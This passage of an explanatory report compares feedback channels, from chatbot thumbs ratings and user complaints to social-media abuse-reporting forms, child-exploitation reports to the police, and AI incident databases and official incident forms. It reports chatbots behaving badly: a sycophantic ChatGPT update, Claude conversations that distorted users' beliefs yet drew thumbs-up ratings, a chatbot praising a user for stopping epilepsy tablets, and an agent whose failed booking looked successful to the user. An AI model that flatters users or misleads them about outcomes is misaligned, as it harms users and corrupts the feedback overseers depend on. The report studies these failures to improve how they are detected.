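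OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback from the thumbs ratings probably amplified the problem. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives the ratings a larger role. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI doesn't report training a version without the thumbs data, which would have helped to show how much the ratings mattered.

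According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the *Times* that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

If OpenAI is right, the testers' remark was nearly as vague as a thumbs-down, because they said something was wrong without identifying the fault. But if the employees are right, the testers had named the fault and the company launched anyway, so the information reached it and the failure was in how it made the decision.

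These testers were experienced model designers, so their expertise may have mattered more than the format of their feedback. It isn't clear how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. Lambert writes that models with odd behaviour are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them.

A coarse score could also have revealed the problem if it had measured the right thing, such as how often the model endorsed bad ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

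Better evidence for the value of free text comes from a month earlier, in March 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that these emails alerted the company to behaviour it hadn't seen before. The senders were delighted, so they would probably have pressed thumbs-up if they had used the rating buttons instead.

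The emails didn't prevent the April launch or lead to a quick fix. OpenAI's rollback restored the version from late March, and Altman soon described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, or that the user would hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the risks on a four-level scale, and in a validation test more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

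Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up, compared with the average |
| --- | --- |
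| Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgement against their own values | Substantially lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Substantially lower |

A likely explanation is that ratings reflect only the harm users have noticed. Someone who regrets sending a message has noticed it, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory thinks the chatbot helped.

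The study can't show that riskier answers caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated safer answers. Topic alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since Sharma and colleagues found it in every topic they examined.

An overall approval rate would probably not reveal such cases, because the worst ones are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs.

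The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk rose during the study, particularly around June 2025. This might reflect changes in the model or its users, but it could also reflect a change in who gave ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about those mistakes, so other conversations make up a larger share of the ratings.

A trained reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, whereas selecting by raw thumbs ratings might raise it.

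### Feedback in the user's next message

Some users explain what is wrong with an answer in the conversation, for example by asking the chatbot to label a chart axis it left blank. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and marked every message in which the user reacted to the previous answer. Users often criticized the answer but rarely praised it. In 30 of the 34 conversations from WildChat, the user's second message contained feedback.

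Liu and colleagues' figure is 88%, compared with 18% in the much larger sample that *WildReward* took from the same collection. Part of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for missing details as negative feedback, while *WildReward* treated related follow-up questions as neutral unless they contained explicit feedback. Liu and colleagues' sample was also very small, and feedback was more common in longer conversations.

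Software also has trouble recognising feedback. GPT-4o-mini classified messages as positive, negative or neither with 55% accuracy. Even when feedback is classified correctly, training on it can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise chatbots for answering inappropriate requests, and *WildReward* found that users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused.

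Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint was useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, once given only the user's request and once given the original answer and the complaint as well. They trained two older models on the rewrites, using 20,000 conversations for each set. The table shows scores for the WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex ones.

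| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, marked only as liked or disliked | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random answers, rewritten from the request | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Disliked answers, rewritten from the request | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
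| Disliked answers, rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison, because they differ only in what GPT-4o-mini was given when it rewrote the answers. Using the complaint helped both models on the short questions but hurt both on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. A developer can learn from a complaint about an unlabelled chart what one user wanted, but the next user may want something different.

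The second row doesn't measure the value of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because the researchers inferred approval from users' messages. The rewritten answers also came from a stronger model, which gave them an advantage.

Kleine Buening and colleagues got more encouraging results with a newer model and a different training method, so the value of written feedback seems to depend heavily on how developers use it.

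### What the conversation shows and what only the user knows

Even if a user doesn't explain a rating, a developer can read the conversation and find a factual error, an unnecessary refusal or a question that the user had to ask three times. The log may also include things the user never saw. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a user would have given a thumbs-up in the belief that their trip was booked, but a developer with the full log could see that the booking had failed.

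The conversation can also contradict the rating. If the woman who stopped taking her epilepsy tablets had given the chatbot's praise a thumbs-up, a reviewer could still recognise the reply as dangerous. But a person or software has to read the conversations users liked as well as those they disliked.

Even a complete conversation lacks some evidence. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat, so a reviewer might be unable to tell that Claude had misquoted a document.

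Only the user knows what happened after the conversation, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so. Those who do come back may be unable to change their rating, as in the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied. If a user of that version gave a thumbs-up the evening she stopped taking her tablets on the chatbot's advice, and later had a seizure, her rating would still have counted as approval.

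## Abuse reporting forms on online platforms

Social media platforms let people report other users' posts by pressing a button, often called a *flag*, and usually choosing from a menu. The moderator can normally read the post, just as a thumbs-down sometimes arrives with its conversation, but can't see what only the reporter knows, such as who the sender is or what he did last week.

### A thin vocabulary

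Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called flags a "thin form of communication" and compared the forms that platforms used at the time. Vine, a short-video service, had a single "report a post" button. Users couldn't give a reason, say how bad the video was or withdraw the report. YouTube had the most detailed form, with menus and submenus, a field for the moment in the video where the problem appeared, and a 500-character text box.

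Crawford and Gillespie's main objection is that the platform decides in advance what a complaint can be about, and longer menus don't resolve this. On the photo site Flickr, users could report only that a picture had the wrong rating, even if they thought it had no place on the site. None of the forms had an option for a post that was disturbing but ought to stay up. In 2009, many viewers flagged a graphic video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests, but YouTube kept it because of its news value. A viewer who agreed with that decision could only leave the video unflagged. The absence of a flag is even harder to interpret than a flag, because people who don't press the button may not know it exists.

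Crawford and Gillespie suggest that this vagueness can suit platforms. A company can cite flags as evidence of what the community wants when it removes a post, and discount them when it wants to keep one. Their evidence comes mostly from public disputes, so it shows that companies could benefit from vague flags, but not that they make flags vague for that reason.

### What the moderator doesn't see

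In another invented example, a journalist's former partner has been waiting outside her flat at night. He comments "Love the new blue door" under one of her articles. Within an hour, a dozen accounts she doesn't recognise post the same comment.

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) reproduces the screens she would have seen on Facebook. She could choose "Violence, hate or exploitation", then "Credible threat to safety", and submit the report. The moderator would receive a compliment about a door, labelled as a credible threat.

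Each report usually covers a single post. The writers' organisation PEN America and its partner Meedan interviewed nearly two dozen writers, technologists and other experts for *Shouting into the Void*, and examined the forms on five large platforms. They found that few platforms let people report posts in batches or say that a post is part of a campaign. The journalist might have to file 13 reports, each about a harmless-looking sentence. In 2021 Facebook adopted a policy against coordinated mass harassment that covers posts even if they break no other rule. Moderators can't apply it unless they know about the pattern, and the journalist, who can see the pattern, has no easy way to report it.

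Moderators may not see the sender's history either. TikTok told PEN America that it doesn't show moderators details of previous reports or decisions because these might bias them. That seems fair to someone accused of a single insult, but it also hides the repetition that can turn a remark into harassment.

Many forms accept only one category. Leigh Honeywell, who founded an anti-abuse start-up, told PEN America that reporting a hateful threat only as a threat "erases an important part of what makes the threat serious". Kristiana de Leon, a city council member in Washington state, often reported the same Facebook post several times under different categories. She worried that a later report might have cancelled the one she thought most important.

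Meta and TikTok told PEN America that they check each reported post against all their rules, whichever category the user picks. PEN America couldn't verify this. If it is true, a wrong category does little harm once a moderator opens the report, but it may affect how soon one does. Crawford and Gillespie found that YouTube reviewed reports of sexual content involving minors immediately, while reports in other categories could wait.

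Moderators may also misunderstand reports of coded language. Corry Will, who makes educational science videos, described a post containing a number that referred to suicide rates among trans people. He called it a well-known *dog whistle*, a message whose meaning only some readers recognise. A moderator who didn't recognise it would think that Will had "just reported a number".

Similar pictures can also call for opposite decisions. Facebook users once flagged a still of two men kissing in the British soap opera *EastEnders* as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public outcry. An interviewee in Lebanon told PEN America about reporting pictures of two men kissing that were posted without the men's consent. The men were not openly gay, and exposure could put them in serious danger. The interviewee expected Facebook's moderators to miss this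 because they wouldn't know the local context. A category such as "sexual content" describes both cases badly, but one sentence from the reporter in Lebanon could explain the danger.

A menu could capture some of this context. *Related Activity Report*, a design recommendation from the Anti-Defamation League, proposes ready-made options such as "This user is also harassing me offline", together with a field for links and explanations. The journalist could report the most alarming fact in her case with one click, but she would still need to explain the door in writing.

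### Complaints that people never send

A form also affects which complaints reach the platform. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged posts, most of them from marginalised groups. They typically used their own conscience to decide that a post was wrong, then looked for the closest category. Few consulted the platform's rules.

Some gave up before that stage. One woman thought Twitter should remove a post claiming that a victim of sexual assault was lying, but she didn't report it because she expected the company to treat it as an opinion. Natalie Wynn, who makes YouTube videos, told PEN America that she didn't know whether calling a trans woman a man counted as hate speech or harassment, so she blocked the sender instead of filing a report. Other interviewees hesitated to report a single abusive comment because they thought "harassment" had to involve repeated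 acts, which most platforms' rules don't require.

PEN America found that people sometimes don't report a post if it contains no openly abusive words and the form gives them no room to explain why it is abusive. A post that reveals a trans person's former name is one example. If this is common, platforms will undercount the kinds of abuse that moderators find hardest to recognise. The missing reports wouldn't appear in the "other" category either, because these people never submit the form.

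Neither set of interviews can show how common this is. Both groups of researchers sought out people with experience of abuse or reporting, who may have more complicated cases than most users. The reports themselves may also be noisy. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said he might flag a post without looking at it if a friend asked him to, and some people file false reports to silence others.

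### An experiment with 54 forms

Shim and Jhaver tested how the parts of a form affect the people who use it. They showed 2,936 American adults seven posts that broke typical platform rules, including racist abuse and advice to drink bleach to prevent Covid-19. Each participant chose one post and reported it through a mock form. The researchers assigned people at random to one of 54 forms, which combined four features:

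- **Categories:** none, nine categories, or nine categories with subcategories.
- **Guidelines:** none, short guidelines, or guidelines with examples.
- **Text box:** absent or present.
- **Closing message:** a thank-you that mentioned a human moderator, an automated moderator or neither.

Participants then rated the form on seven-point scales. Shim and Jhaver used the first question in the table to measure *voice*, the sense of having a say in the process.

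| What participants rated | Without a text box | With a text box | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether they could fully express their objections | 4.94 | 5.67 | Yes |
| Whether they could see how the review works | 5.27 | 5.33 | No |
| Whether the review would treat all reporters alike | 5.54 | 5.55 | No |
| How demanding the form was | 3.66 | 3.86 | Yes |

The text box increased people's sense of having a voice by about half a standard deviation and their sense of burden by about a ninth of a standard deviation. It did not significantly change how likely they said they were to flag posts in future.

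When the form had no text box, people given categories rated their felt voice about 0.35 points higher than people without them, and subcategories added nothing further. Categories made no significant difference to felt voice when there was a text box. Guidelines with examples raised the rating for seeing how the review works from 5.15 to 5.44. Naming the type of moderator had no significant effect on any of the three fairness ratings.

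All these results measure perceptions. No moderator read the text, so the experiment can't show whether the text would have led to better decisions. The voice question is also close to asking whether the form has a text box. People may agree that they can "fully express" their objections because the space is there, even if they have nothing to add.

The participants probably had little to add, because they were reporting strangers' posts from a list. The experiment therefore leaves out the situation in which free text should help a moderator most, when someone is reporting a person they know, such as a former partner who is waiting outside. The analysis also excludes 496 people who quit partway through the survey, so the ratings can't show whether the text box led some people to quit.

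When Shim and Jhaver asked for suggestions, 90 people wanted to select more than one category and 45 wanted more categories to choose from. Another 15 wanted to rate how severe a post was, and 14 wanted to highlight the part that broke the rules. The researchers deliberately made three of the posts hard to classify, which probably encouraged such requests. They also discarded answers that merely named a feature, such as "text box", so the counts are not evidence that people prefer better menus to room to write.

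Researchers could test whether free text improves decisions by showing reporters' explanations to one group of moderators but not to another. They could then compare both groups' decisions with those of experts who knew the full circumstances.

### Asking what happened

A platform can also change what its reporting form asks. In December 2021 Twitter announced a trial of a "symptoms-first" form with a small group of American users. The new form asked users what had happened, rather than which rule a tweet had broken as the old form did. It then suggested a rule that might apply and asked whether the suggestion was right. Twitter compared this to a doctor asking where it hurts instead of expecting the patient to diagnose a broken leg.

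According to Twitter, the vast majority of reports concerned tweets that upset people but didn't meet the criteria for a violation. The old form therefore made most people who filed reports name a rule when no rule clearly applied. The new form suggested a rule, and a user who rejected it would show Twitter a possible gap in its reporting system. Users could also say which aspect of their identity a tweet had attacked, add context, and include several tweets from the same account.

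Twitter released the form to everyone in June 2022. Engadget reported that, according to Twitter, "actionable reports" had risen by 50% since testing began. Engadget didn't explain what counted as actionable, or whether the increase was in the number of such reports or in their share of all reports. If it was in the number, part of the increase could have come from people filing more reports of every kind. Twitter had also changed several parts of the form at once, so the figure can't show which change helped.

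The new form still relied on menus. Screenshots reproduced by PEN America show users choosing from lists at successive steps and adding written context. If the 50% figure is right, it supports asking better questions more than it supports using free text. It would also fit Xu and colleagues' theoretical result that changing the question can matter more than adding options. People who report abuse can say what happened to them even if they don't know how Twitter words its rules.

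During the trial, Fay Johnson, a director of product management at Twitter, said the approach "helps us address unknown unknowns", including new problems that the company might not have rules for yet. Twitter's announcement gives no example of a problem discovered this way.

Elon Musk bought Twitter later in 2022 and made deep cuts to its safety teams. PEN America was unsure whether the new form would survive. Shim and Jhaver later described reporting on X (formerly Twitter) as a multi-step process in which users say what is inappropriate about a post. That description could fit either a symptoms-first form or an ordinary set of menus.

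### Empty fields in reports to the police

Platforms also file reports themselves. American law requires them to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs this service and forwards the reports to the police.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study in which researchers interviewed 66 people in technology companies, law enforcement and civil society. Police officers struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person who had uploaded one file, yet one investigation could lead nowhere while the other uncovered ongoing abuse. An officer could not have predicted from the reports which investigation would uncover abuse.

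The interviews suggest that officers can do more with a report if it includes the following details:

- Information about the suspect, especially the internet address used for the upload.
- Information about the victim, including location.
- The file or chat itself.
- The time of the incident, with an explanation of what the platform means by that time.

Most of these details fit in fixed fields. Platforms could supply many of them automatically, but executives may not be willing to spend engineers' time on it. NCMEC is also reluctant to give platforms written advice. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, a court might treat the platforms as government agents too and exclude evidence they had found without a warrant.

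The CyberTipline form has a tick box marked "File Viewed by Company". The answer carries at most one bit, but it can determine whether an investigator may look at the evidence. Under a 2021 appeals court ruling, the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the platform viewed it before sending the report. If the platform leaves the box blank, NCMEC can't open the file and the police may need a warrant.

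Another box, "Potential Meme", is for illegal material that people share widely out of outrage or as a misguided joke. If platforms submit such files without viewing them or ticking this box, the police have to spend a lot of time closing reports that lead nowhere.

Two years after the study, many reports still lacked basic facts. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the share of Grindr's reports that included a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025, when the dating app filed 111,334 reports. NCMEC labels some reports "informational", partly because platforms provide too little detail. According to NCMEC's *Briefly*, some police agencies have chosen not to receive these reports.

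A label can also combine cases that have little in common. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 1.5 million reports linked to generative AI. The table uses figures from NCMEC's data page and *The work never stops*.

| What the reports concerned | Number of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Possible abuse material that Amazon found in AI training data | More than 1.1 million |
| Offenders who possessed AI-generated abuse material, made it or tried to make it | More than 182,000 |
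| A link to generative AI, but too little information to show how anyone had used it | More than 133,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), NCMEC's McNulty says that Amazon's reports gave little or no information about where the material came from or who had shared it, so her team could do nothing with them. Amazon counted 1,098,047 reports about material from the public web and, after human review, judged 99.60% of them to be false positives, which leaves about 4,400.

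The shared label also misled journalists, who treated the total number of "Generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that nearly 80% of those reports involved no such material. Separate categories for material that offenders made with AI and for material that companies found in training data would have prevented this mistake without any free text.

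### Legal explanations from people who aren't lawyers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives written explanations a formal role. Article 16 requires platforms to provide an easy way to report illegal content. Under Article 16(2), the form should let people give a substantiated explanation of why they think the content is illegal, their name and email address, and a statement that they are reporting in good faith. The explanation can have legal consequences because a valid report may give the platform knowledge of illegal content and so remove its protection from liability.

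Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025), in *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, studied the conflict between legal detail and ease of use in reporting forms. In 12 interviews, they showed diagrams of Facebook's and TikTok's forms to regulators, lawyers and other specialists. Most interviewees didn't think users should have to know the law. One regulator said even lawyers find it hard to decide whether some content breaks criminal law.

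The Act requires reporters to explain why a post is illegal, while Twitter's redesign has them say what happened. The journalist could describe the man outside her flat and the comment about her door, but she might not know which offence he had committed. A text box for the legal explanation could therefore produce a worse account than a menu for reporting what happened. Another regulator told Sekwenz and colleagues that users often leave out the information needed to judge a case, so asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee a useful one.

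The specialists thought the legal route could also discourage people from reporting, through requests for a name, warnings about legal consequences and long sequences of screens. One said that some pages advise users to consult a lawyer before filling in the form. Reporting a post under the platform's own rules was easier, and two specialists noted that platforms receive more of those reports than reports of illegal content. This doesn't prove that the legal forms deter people, since many posts break a platform's rules without breaking the law.

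Facebook had four versions of its form for reporting illegal content, one each for France, Germany and Austria and one for the rest of the EU. None of the specialists interviewed, who included regulators, had known this beforehand. If the versions sort complaints differently, a difference between two countries' totals could come from the forms instead of the content.

The specialists didn't all agree about the burden, and one legal adviser didn't think that platforms expected much legal knowledge from users. Sekwenz and colleagues didn't interview ordinary users, so they identified likely obstacles but didn't measure how many people each one stops. Several of the specialists' organisations had already built their own reporting tools. Some ask for less information than the platforms do, and one helps people report content even if they aren't sure of the legal definitions.

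## AI incident databases and official incident forms

The editors of AI incident databases work mostly from news articles, so unlike most people who report abuse, they have rarely seen the incidents themselves. They can't add facts that a journalist left out, but they keep the articles' text and can return to it when their categories turn out to be inadequate.

A record in the AI Incident Database takes shape in three stages:

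1. Someone submits a report, usually a news article but sometimes a legal claim or another public disclosure.
2. Editors decide whether it describes an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm. They group reports of the same event under one numbered incident.
3. Outside organisations apply their own taxonomies to the incidents.

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, counted more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports in it. The database lists dangers that haven't yet led to harm separately, as "issues". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, calls these "hazards".

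The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries.

| Taxonomy | What it records | Incidents coded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | The type of harm, who suffered it, and the sector | 214 by 2024 |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | What the system was for, what technology it used, and how it failed | 188 by 2024 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | The type of risk, and whether a human or an AI caused it, on purpose or not, before or after release | The whole database in 2025, using a language model |

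The contributors are responsible for their own codes, which sit beside the reports instead of replacing them.

### Recoding old reports

Human annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to fewer than a third of the incidents by 2024. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that used a language model to classify the entire database under MIT's taxonomy, which MIT published after many of the incidents had happened.

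MIT's seven domains describe types of risk, so they have no category for deaths, lost money or damaged property. Because Mylius expected policymakers to ask about these, he had the model rate the same reports on the ten harm categories that MIT's tracker started with.

Both steps were possible only because the database kept more than its original codes. The code "misinformation" doesn't record whether anyone died, so reanalyzing the codes could not have separated the fatal cases from the rest.

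Recoding also makes it easier to update a taxonomy and still compare different years. When MIT adds a category such as psychological harm, it can look for that harm in older reports too. The comparison still won't be perfect, because a journalist writing ten years ago may not have asked how victims felt. A rise in recorded psychological harm could therefore partly reflect a change in what journalists write about.

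### Cases that are hard to count

Some incidents don't fit a record with one date and one victim. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues explain that nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. When the incident ended is just as unclear, because many of the families' children went into foster care. Editors could also have recorded a separate incident for each family.

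The AI Incident Database lists the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single incident, number 101. A count of incidents therefore gives it the same weight as number 415, an offensive Facebook translation about the King of Thailand's birthday. Readers can see the difference in the reports on each incident, but not in the total.

Other cases have no identifiable victim. YouTube allegedly recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The editors couldn't say that any particular viewer had been harmed, but they included the case because of the possible harm to society.

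A chatbot with millions of users can also make the same mistake thousands of times, and a separate entry for each would swamp the database. The editors proposed recording such repeats as *variants* of a known incident if they involve the same system, similar harm and the same causes. But editors often don't know the cause, so they can't always tell a variant from a new fault that looks the same from outside.

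Better definitions don't remove all of this ambiguity. After CSET revised its definitions, examples and instructions several times, its annotators disagreed less, but some disagreement remained. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement partly to the annotators' different cultural and personal experiences.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy keeps more of the evidence behind each code. Annotators save the relevant passage from the report, write down their reasoning, and mark each cause as "known" or "potential". This label preserves uncertainty that the code alone would lose, and a later editor who finds new evidence can upgrade a potential cause to a known one or delete it.

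### Why the MIT classifier rates severity without the commentary

Mylius split the language model's work into two steps:

1. The model reads the reports on an incident, writes a summary, lists the harms by category and assigns MIT's codes.
2. The model rates how severe each harm was. For this step it sees only the structured list of harms, without the commentary from the original reports.

He withheld the commentary because it had contributed to misclassifications. One possible reason is that a model could rate an incident by the tone of the coverage instead of the severity of the harm. For example, a columnist might call a small data leak a catastrophe, while a local paper might report a death in one flat sentence.

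This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality. The reports contained more information than the list of harms, but the model used some of it badly. The drawback is that the model can't find a harm in the second step if it overlooked that harm in the first.

Spot checks suggested that the model's severity rating may have differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. On the tracker's current five-level scale, two points would separate the lowest level from the middle one. Disagreement was more common for harms that depend on interpretation than for quantified harms. In a few cases the gap was much wider, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or contradicted each other. The tool stores a short justification for each code, so an analyst can check a surprising rating.

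The MIT AI Risk Repository now states that the classifier agrees with the human expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It gives no figure, and the comparison is reassuring only if experts agree well. MIT still advises checking any trend in the data before relying on it.

### What researchers found by rereading the reports

Several research teams have read the text of incident reports and found cases that existing taxonomies didn't cover. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. The team started with published lists of harms and technical failures and changed them when incidents didn't fit.

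Of the 41 harms in the final version of the list, all but one had already appeared in the earlier work reviewed for it. The new one was "overburdening ecosystems". For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages after receiving more poor AI-generated submissions than their editors could handle.

The list of causes needed far more work because it came from a taxonomy of engineering failures, while many of the incidents came from the way people had used a system that worked as designed. Li and colleagues added causes such as malicious use and the use of AI where people expected human work. They counted 301 use-related failures, compared with 239 in the other three groups combined. The earlier taxonomy was only meant to cover engineering, so an analyst who applied it to every incident would have been using it outside its intended scope.

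Li and colleagues' own codes also lose information. They recorded at most two harms per incident, and they assumed the worst when a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and they coded the decision as a mistake that caused significant harm. The report doesn't establish that it was a mistake, but someone who saw only the code couldn't tell that.

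*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC. The researchers argue that earlier work focused on companies that reuse people's data to train AI. They found about as many cases in which an organisation reused data to run an AI system. In one of these, a regional police office secretly tested analytics software on real citizens' personal data. The difference matters for prevention because the two kinds of reuse happen at different stages, and often in different organisations.

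The same study incidentally tested how well labels identify relevant cases. The researchers downloaded 622 reports and selected the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethics issues. They then read 20 of the reports without those labels and found that 12 fitted the study's definitions. If the same share of all the unlabelled reports did, the labels missed about 250 relevant cases, more than they identified. A sample of 20 is too small to make that estimate reliable, but large enough to show that the labels missed many cases. The researchers kept to the labelled reports because the others showed similar patterns.

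In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of 9,705 entries from three incident repositories, with one news article for each. They had GPT-5-mini extract what organisations and others had done in response to the incidents, then compared the results with a taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk that MIT had compiled from 13 published frameworks.

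Those frameworks mostly describe what organisations should do, but the news articles also described companies denying that anything was wrong, courts intervening and victims receiving compensation. Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories and nine subcategories for these responses. Between 37% and 42% of all labels, depending on the repository, fell into the new subcategories. Some of these overlap with MIT's original ones, so some of the responses would already have had a category.

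The new categories describe responses to failures. They show that a taxonomy based on policy documents can miss what people actually do, but they aren't evidence that text reveals new kinds of failure.

The study also checked a sample of 375 extracted statements for lost information, and a second language model rated 87% of them faithful to the article. Most of the others described the right action but dropped a hedge or left out who had made the claim. Although the output is still text, these omissions would leave a reader more certain than the journalist was. For example, "the company says it has fixed the fault" might become "the company fixed the fault".

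All these researchers set out to build taxonomies, so they had a reason to look for missing categories. None compared their results with those of analysts who had only the old codes, or tested whether reading the text would have revealed a new problem sooner.

### Causes that nobody wrote down

Keeping a report's full text doesn't help if the text lacks the facts an overseer needs. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a Tesla that allegedly braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and another for Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Engineers would probably fix these faults in different ways, but Paeth and colleagues note that reports of similar crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. Another entry concerns a federal investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

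An analyst can count the crashes in reports like these but can't tell whether a dozen cars failed in the same way or in several different ways. Similarly, if a company released the date, place and injuries for each crash but withheld its description of what happened, analysts could compare crash totals but couldn't check whether a software update had fixed the fault behind last year's crashes.

Missing causes are common in other fields too. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, 15 of the 202 reports gave no cause at all, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often had too little information to establish what had caused a harm. Developers and the organisations that use their systems are the most likely to know, but each group disclosed fewer than 5% of the 202 incidents.

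Press coverage also makes some events more visible than others. Lawsuits and fines are often public, while companies usually retrain a model or change its monitoring without announcing it. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore describe their taxonomy as a record of publicly visible responses. MIT's tracker codes only 2% of incidents as arising before a system's release, but that figure probably reflects what the press reports more than when AI systems fail.

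Developers don't always know what caused an incident either, because their customers may have modified the system or the logs may be incomplete. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to be missing even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

### What official forms ask for

An official form can ask for facts that a journalist would struggle to obtain. The table compares three designs.

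| | OECD framework | EU template for high-risk systems | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Anyone | The system's provider | Developers of the largest models, who must report, and members of the public, who may |
| Answers in words | Title, description, steps to reproduce the incident | Findings so far, corrective actions, plans for further investigation, possible root causes | A short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies |
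| Answers in boxes or fixed fields | Severity, type of harm, affected groups, industry, level of autonomy | Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment, and whether the assessment is still adequate | The date, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model |
| Status in December 2026 | A model for countries to adopt | Draft published in September 2025, with duties for high-risk systems postponed | In force |

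The OECD's version relies most heavily on menus. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 questions, seven of them mandatory. Most of the menus end with "other (specify)", so a person whose case doesn't fit can explain why. This makes the category much more useful than a plain "other", but only if somebody reads the explanations.

If the woman who had a seizure after stopping her epilepsy tablets filled in this form, she would have to choose "physical" harm and decide whether the chatbot was a direct cause or a contributing factor. She could mention the praise and the phone call she didn't make in the mandatory description. An optional question about whether and how the incident was linked to the AI model has a short text field, where she could explain that the chatbot had given better advice in the spring. The system's name and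 version are also optional, even though an engineer investigating a recent update would want to know the version first.

The OECD's method for choosing the questions may explain some of these priorities. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They chose ten because they appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 to fill gaps. Favoring common questions makes it easier to combine data from different countries, but questions that appear in few existing systems are less likely to be included. Perset and colleagues suggest that countries may want further guidelines for collecting information about causes from people with inside knowledge.

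The EU's draft form, the European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), puts more weight on causes. The provider writes its preliminary conclusions in an open box and later assesses possible root causes in another. If it decides that the incident wasn't reportable after all, it must also explain why in writing. The yes-or-no questions mostly check whether the provider has completed a task.

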